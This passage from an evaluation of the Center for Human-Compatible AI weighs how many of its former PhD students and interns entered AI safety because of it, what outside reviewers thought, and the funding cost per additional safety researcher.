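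The follow-ups from 2017 and 2018 are less certain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and Fisac, who did much of that work, were at Berkeley before the center opened, as were their supervisors. They would probably have written some of the same papers, perhaps more slowly and with more time spent on work for their other grants.

The center deserves more credit for the later work. Gleave's work on adversarial policies relied on a student who arrived in 2017 and an engineer the center employed. The analysis of raters who can't see everything and the off-switch game with a better-informed machine both had interns as first authors. These people might have done equally good research elsewhere, but probably not on those questions.

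AssistanceZero is the clearest example of work that probably wouldn't have been done for years without the center. It appeared nine years after the founding paper on assistance games, and in that time few researchers outside Russell's and Dragan's circle had tried to make these games work at scale. That lack of outside interest also makes the work less influential.

Others would probably have done the research that companies wanted. OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT, a test of harmful answers, but researchers at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety and elsewhere released a rival test, HarmBench, in the same month. Labs also had strong reasons to investigate flattery and deception in their own chatbots. The center may have got to some of these problems first and so saved the field months, or a year or two.

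### Who was already on the way?

At least eight of the 16 former PhD students on CHAI's list began in or before 2016. Five were well into their degrees when the center opened. The other three, Dennis, Gates and Kurutach, started in 2016, so they must have applied to Berkeley months before the launch. The center can't have drawn any of the eight to the university, but it could have changed what they did there.

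Public accounts give some idea of how nine of the 16 came to the subject. They include CHAI's short biographies of its former students and Russell's descriptions of several of them to donors in 2020.

| Former student | PhD began | Route to AI safety | The center's likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | Worked with Dragan while in another lab | Small, since the PhD was nearly over |
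| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | Turned to safety at Berkeley by mid-2016 | Kept him going, but didn't convert him |
| Jaime Fisac | 2013 | Took Russell's course in spring 2016, then attended the center's seminar | Sustained an existing interest |
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | Became convinced while working on program synthesis | Gave him somewhere to do the work |
| Vael Gates | 2016 | Came from neuroscience and joined two of the center's projects | Possibly large |
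| Michael Dennis | 2016 | Came from theoretical computer science | Possibly large, but he now works mainly on other things |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | Became interested through a course | Sustained an existing interest |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | Credits 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | Small |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Studied self-modifying AI with Marcus Hutter and others in 2016 | Gave him somewhere to do the work |

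The course that interested Milli in the center's work must have been the one that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the center existed. Russell credits the center's courses, but Milli was the first author of "Should Robots be Obedient?", which appeared in May 2017, and the center's researchers didn't teach their first course after the launch until fall 2018. The spring 2016 course also interested Fisac. It needed only two professors and a classroom, so Russell would have taught it whether or not Open Philanthropy funded the center.

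Shah is the hardest case to judge, and the most important because of the job he has now. He had already decided that safety mattered when he joined the center in fall 2017, so the center didn't persuade him. But as a fourth-year student changing subjects, he needed a new supervisor, funding and colleagues who knew the new field, and the center offered all three at the university where he was already enrolled. Without it he could have asked Russell or Dragan to take him on anyway, left for a safety organization without finishing his PhD, or completed the degree he had started and switched afterwards. In each case he might still have ended up at DeepMind, though perhaps later and without the newsletter that made him widely known, which began as emails for people at the center.

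Gates is the best candidate for someone the center really converted. Gates studied how people infer one another's beliefs and intentions, which leads naturally to ordinary psychology research. At the center, Gates helped write a paper on assistance games and studied how to combine the wishes of several people, and later interviewed AI researchers about extreme risks. It's easy to see the center's influence in these choices, though Gates may have had other reasons for them.

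The other seven biographies give almost no clue. Gleave came from a machine learning group at Cambridge, Toyer had worked on computer vision and automated planning, and Chan had studied forecasting, but none of their entries explains what persuaded them. People writing for the center's own website also have little reason to mention that they would have done the same work elsewhere, which makes it more telling that several of them credit something else. Steven Wang, an intern who became one of the center's engineers, traces his interest to the 80,000 Hours career guide.

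### What the center offered people who were already interested

Russell told donors that Berkeley's AI admissions committee had seen more and more applicants mention the center by name. A record six new PhD students joined in fall 2020 to work with him and Dragan. Several of the center's faculty sat on the committee, so they were well placed to notice such a trend but also inclined to welcome it.

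People who name a safety center in their applications have usually already decided to work on safety. The most important thing the center did for its PhD students was probably to bring them to Berkeley and let them spend five years on that work. Without the center, an applicant in 2017 with the same interest might have had to join an ordinary machine learning group, work on its projects and do safety research in the evenings. This fits one of Open Philanthropy's original hopes, that people already focused on safety would have more time for it.

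Russell's account of the training supports this. Students could get technical supervision from many professors at Berkeley, but most of those professors couldn't have told them whether a safety project was worth doing. At the center they heard from visitors with very different approaches, including researchers from OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several other universities. Students who helped design and teach the new courses said the work forced them to understand the field better. The students also valued arguing with one another and being free to choose research on moral grounds, which would have been harder on a defense grant.

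It is much harder to tell whether the center's money created extra places for students. Abbeel supervised Watkins with Trevor Darrell, a Berkeley professor outside the center's faculty, and Kurutach with Russell. Griffiths supervised Gates. Some of these students would have come to Berkeley anyway. The center increased the number of researchers if it paid for students its professors would otherwise have turned away, but if its money replaced other grants, it changed only what some of them worked on. Neither Berkeley nor Open Philanthropy has published the figures needed to tell which happened.

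### Where else could they have gone?

DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety researchers by 2017, but the teams were small and usually wanted people who could already do research. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were other places to work. A student who wanted a PhD in AI safety had few choices.

A funder could also have supported students directly. Open Philanthropy started a PhD fellowship in AI in 2018, which helped pay for Hendrycks's degree, and it later gave Milli an early-career grant for a postdoc. A fellowship lets students choose their own university and supervisor, and the funder doesn't have to pay for a center's staff. Hendrycks did very well under two professors who were only affiliates of the center, but he was unusually productive and arrived with a clear plan, and a less confident student would probably have gained more from a group.

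MATS, the mentoring program where Filan now works, is a closer substitute for the center's internship. 80% of its alumni work on AI safety or security, but most people who apply to an AI safety program already want to work in the field, so that figure doesn't measure how many careers the program changed. The same problem would affect any figure that CHAI published for its interns.

MATS started in late 2021, so it couldn't have helped anyone who interned at Berkeley in the center's first four years. A rejected applicant in 2018 might have found nothing similar, while one in 2026 can apply to several programs. A CHAI internship therefore probably makes less difference now, even if it is as good as ever. Donors have had other choices too. Gavin's suggested places to give in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* included MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants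 to individual researchers, but not the center.

At least seven MATS mentors are former CHAI interns, so the program isn't fully independent of the center. Without the center, some of them might have had less experience to offer or might not have been in the field.

### Would the field have become respectable anyway?

Open Philanthropy also wanted to give AI safety a secure place within mainstream AI. The field was already moving in that direction. In June 2016, the same month as the founding paper on assistance games, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described practical problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. By December 2017, Larks had counted about 95 papers that addressed them. The Future of Life Institute also ran a large grant program for academics. Larks thought the subject had become increasingly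 mainstream and that many of the new researchers were outside the usual organizations.

The center was 16 months old by then and had trained hardly anyone, so it can't have caused much of this early growth. But the announcement of a multi-million-dollar center at Berkeley may have helped skeptics take the subject more seriously. ChatGPT later did far more to attract attention to AI safety than any academic group could.

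A proof by Andrew Critch is a better example of what the center contributed. Suppose two computer programs can read each other's code, and each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch proved that such programs can cooperate even with limited computing power, instead of waiting endlessly for each other. People at MIRI had conjectured the result, and Critch began working it out there, but it was hard to make rigorous enough for peer review. He finished that work at the center, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the proof in 2019. Without the center, the idea would still have existed, but mainstream logicians would have been less likely to read it.

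Russell's group followed the same strategy with its other work, sending most papers to the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. Larks later judged that the center engaged with academia better than many safety organizations did. Larks also saw a drawback, because academics also spend time on subjects that have little to do with extreme risks.

The center's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50, then 90, and then 150 in 2020, when the pandemic forced it online. Russell reported that a little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. This is the only survey evidence the center has offered about its effect on other people, and it is weak. Participants came on the recommendation of earlier ones, they were answering their hosts, and "significant changes" could range from finding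 a new co-author to changing careers.

The workshop could still have been one of the center's better investments. If only one participant in ten made a change that mattered, that would be 15 people in a single year, nearly as many as all the former PhD students on CHAI's list. An online meeting also costs far less than a PhD. Asking participants a year or two later what they had changed would have been more useful than another list of publications.

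Russell also hoped the center would encourage other universities to start their own. His evidence from Toronto was that four professors there, one of them an affiliate of the center, had attended the 2020 workshop and were preparing a proposal for an institute worth $12 million to $24 million. But people already planning a safety institute are likely to attend a safety workshop anyway, so their attendance doesn't show that the center gave them the idea. The appointments of Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Fisac at Princeton are better evidence that the center helped the subject spread.

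### What outside evaluators thought

Larks followed the center for longer than any other public reviewer. In 2017 Larks liked the papers on the off switch and obedience but didn't think they showed that a machine would naturally accept as much correction as safety requires. Larks's favorite paper of that year was possibly the one that introduced modern RLHF, which came from outside the center. (The review also asked the center to keep its website more up to date. The state of its staff list nine years later suggests that the advice didn't take.)

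By December 2020 Larks thought that, of the groups doing first-class technical research, the center could most credibly use more money. Larks planned a significant donation, but worried that Shah's departure was a loss and that academics can get distracted. A year later the center had its $11 million, and Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. Larks read the papers and reviewed them carefully, but had friends at the center. The reviews also deliberately judged organizations by their papers, because outreach and other activities are hard to measure, and so left out most of what Open Philanthropy hoped its money would achieve.

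Other recommendations depended on one another. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the center as one of four organizations for protecting the long-term future. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, then described the center to its readers. Townsend (2021) explained in *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”* that this description relied mainly on the work of Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, the center's largest funder. Townsend was also unsure whether further donations would reduce the risks much, partly because the center might be short of suitable people rather than money.

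Donors have good reason to ask what an additional donation would achieve, but that doesn't measure what the whole center has achieved. A group can be extremely valuable and have no use for more money, as Larks seems to have thought in 2017, or it can be short of money because nobody else thinks it is worth supporting.

As the funder, Open Philanthropy was in the best position to answer the larger question, but its announcement of the 2021 renewal gives the purpose of the new grant without assessing the first five years. Berkeley staff reviewed the announcement before publication, so blunt criticism was unlikely to appear there. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the grant in April 2024, and an earlier total on the EA Forum suggests that it added about $600,000. That is a mildly good sign, since funders rarely add money to grants they regret.

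### What did an additional safety researcher cost?

Open Philanthropy gave $17.7 million directly to Berkeley for the center, or roughly $1.1 million for each of 16 former PhD students. That figure counts any graduates who would have worked on safety anyway, but the funder wanted people who would not otherwise have done so.

| Share of the 16 who owe a safety career to the center | Additional people | Cost of each |
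|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | $4.4 million |
| Half | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Three quarters | 12 | $1.5 million |

The last row is too generous. Only about ten of the 16 clearly work on AI safety now: Shah, Emmons, Toyer, Watkins, Hendrycks, Gleave, Gates, Chan, Filan and Hadfield-Menell. The center can't have caused 12 safety careers among 16 people if only ten of them have one. (Adding Fisac and Sadigh, whose robots have to be safe around people, would bring the number to exactly 12, but the center would then need to have made the difference for every one of them.)

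A better way to estimate the center's effect is to consider the ten separately. Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Hendrycks and Filan had all turned to safety before they joined the center or before it opened. Suppose each had a one-in-four chance of leaving the field without it. The center then added one person, on average, among these four. Much less is known about how the other six came to the subject. If each had an even chance of not working on safety without the center, that adds three more. The total is four people, at $4.4 million per person, which matches the first row of the table. These probabilities are guesses, and someone who knew the ten well could quickly improve on them.

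The amount of money is also uncertain. Some of the $17.7 million paid for students who are still at Berkeley, and for several years the center spent much less than it received. If it had $11 million left at the end of 2021, it had spent about $7 million by then. If it then spent $1.75 million a year, as it planned for 2022, it would have spent about $12 million by the end of 2024, by which time Toyer and Watkins had left. At that total, four additional people would have cost about $3 million each.

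Counting the interns improves the center's result. If the center made the difference for one in 20 of its 77 known interns, that adds about four people, for a total of eight. Including the smaller donors and the grants through BERI, which paid for many of the interns, brings total funding to about $21 million, or about $2.6 million per person.

The internship looks even better by itself. Sixteen weeks at Berkeley cost about $18,500 in pay. If one intern in 20 goes into safety because of the internship, each additional person costs about $370,000. That leaves out the mentors' time and the cost of choosing among applicants, but it is still far below any figure for the PhD students. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a PhD program includes the years of training that most interns who became safety researchers still needed, and that somebody else paid for.

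### What the estimate leaves out

All of these figures assign the center's full cost to training people, as though its research were worthless. A funder who thinks half of the money bought worthwhile research would halve the cost per person, and one who thinks the research alone justified the full cost could count the careers as free. The figures also leave out the value of the workshop, the textbook's new material and the policy work.

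On the other hand, it leaves out what the same money could have done elsewhere. Open Philanthropy could have paid for more fellowships, started a program like MATS several years earlier or supported safety groups at other universities. Some of the center's people would also have been useful elsewhere. If someone would otherwise have joined DeepMind's safety team in 2017, the center may have delayed their contribution while they finished a degree. If someone would otherwise have spent those years making AI more capable, the center added a safety researcher and also slowed capabilities work, which is a second benefit to people who think the technology is advancing too fast. The center may have had the opposite effect on Dennis, who now works mainly on models that generate games.

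The calculation also treats each career as something the center either caused or didn't. Without the center, many of these people would probably have entered the field anyway, a few years later. Starting early helped a lot in 2017, when so few people worked on safety that a newcomer could soon run a team or found an organization. Gleave, Hendrycks and Shah all benefited from starting early. Someone who arrived in 2022 would have found more jobs and more competition for them.

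The share of people who owe their careers to the center affects the result more than any other number in the calculation, and it has the least evidence behind it. Raising it from a quarter to three quarters divides the cost by three, while using $12 million instead of $21 million divides it by less than two. Open Philanthropy could have asked each student on arrival what they would do if the center had turned them down, and asked again when they left. This would have cost almost nothing, and the center could still do it with its current students.

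An average also hides how unequal these careers are. Shah heads a safety team at one of the few companies that build the most capable models, and Hendrycks organized the best-known public warning about extinction. A funder who values Shah's work more than that of the other nine combined should mainly ask what he would have done in the fall of 2017 if the center hadn't existed.
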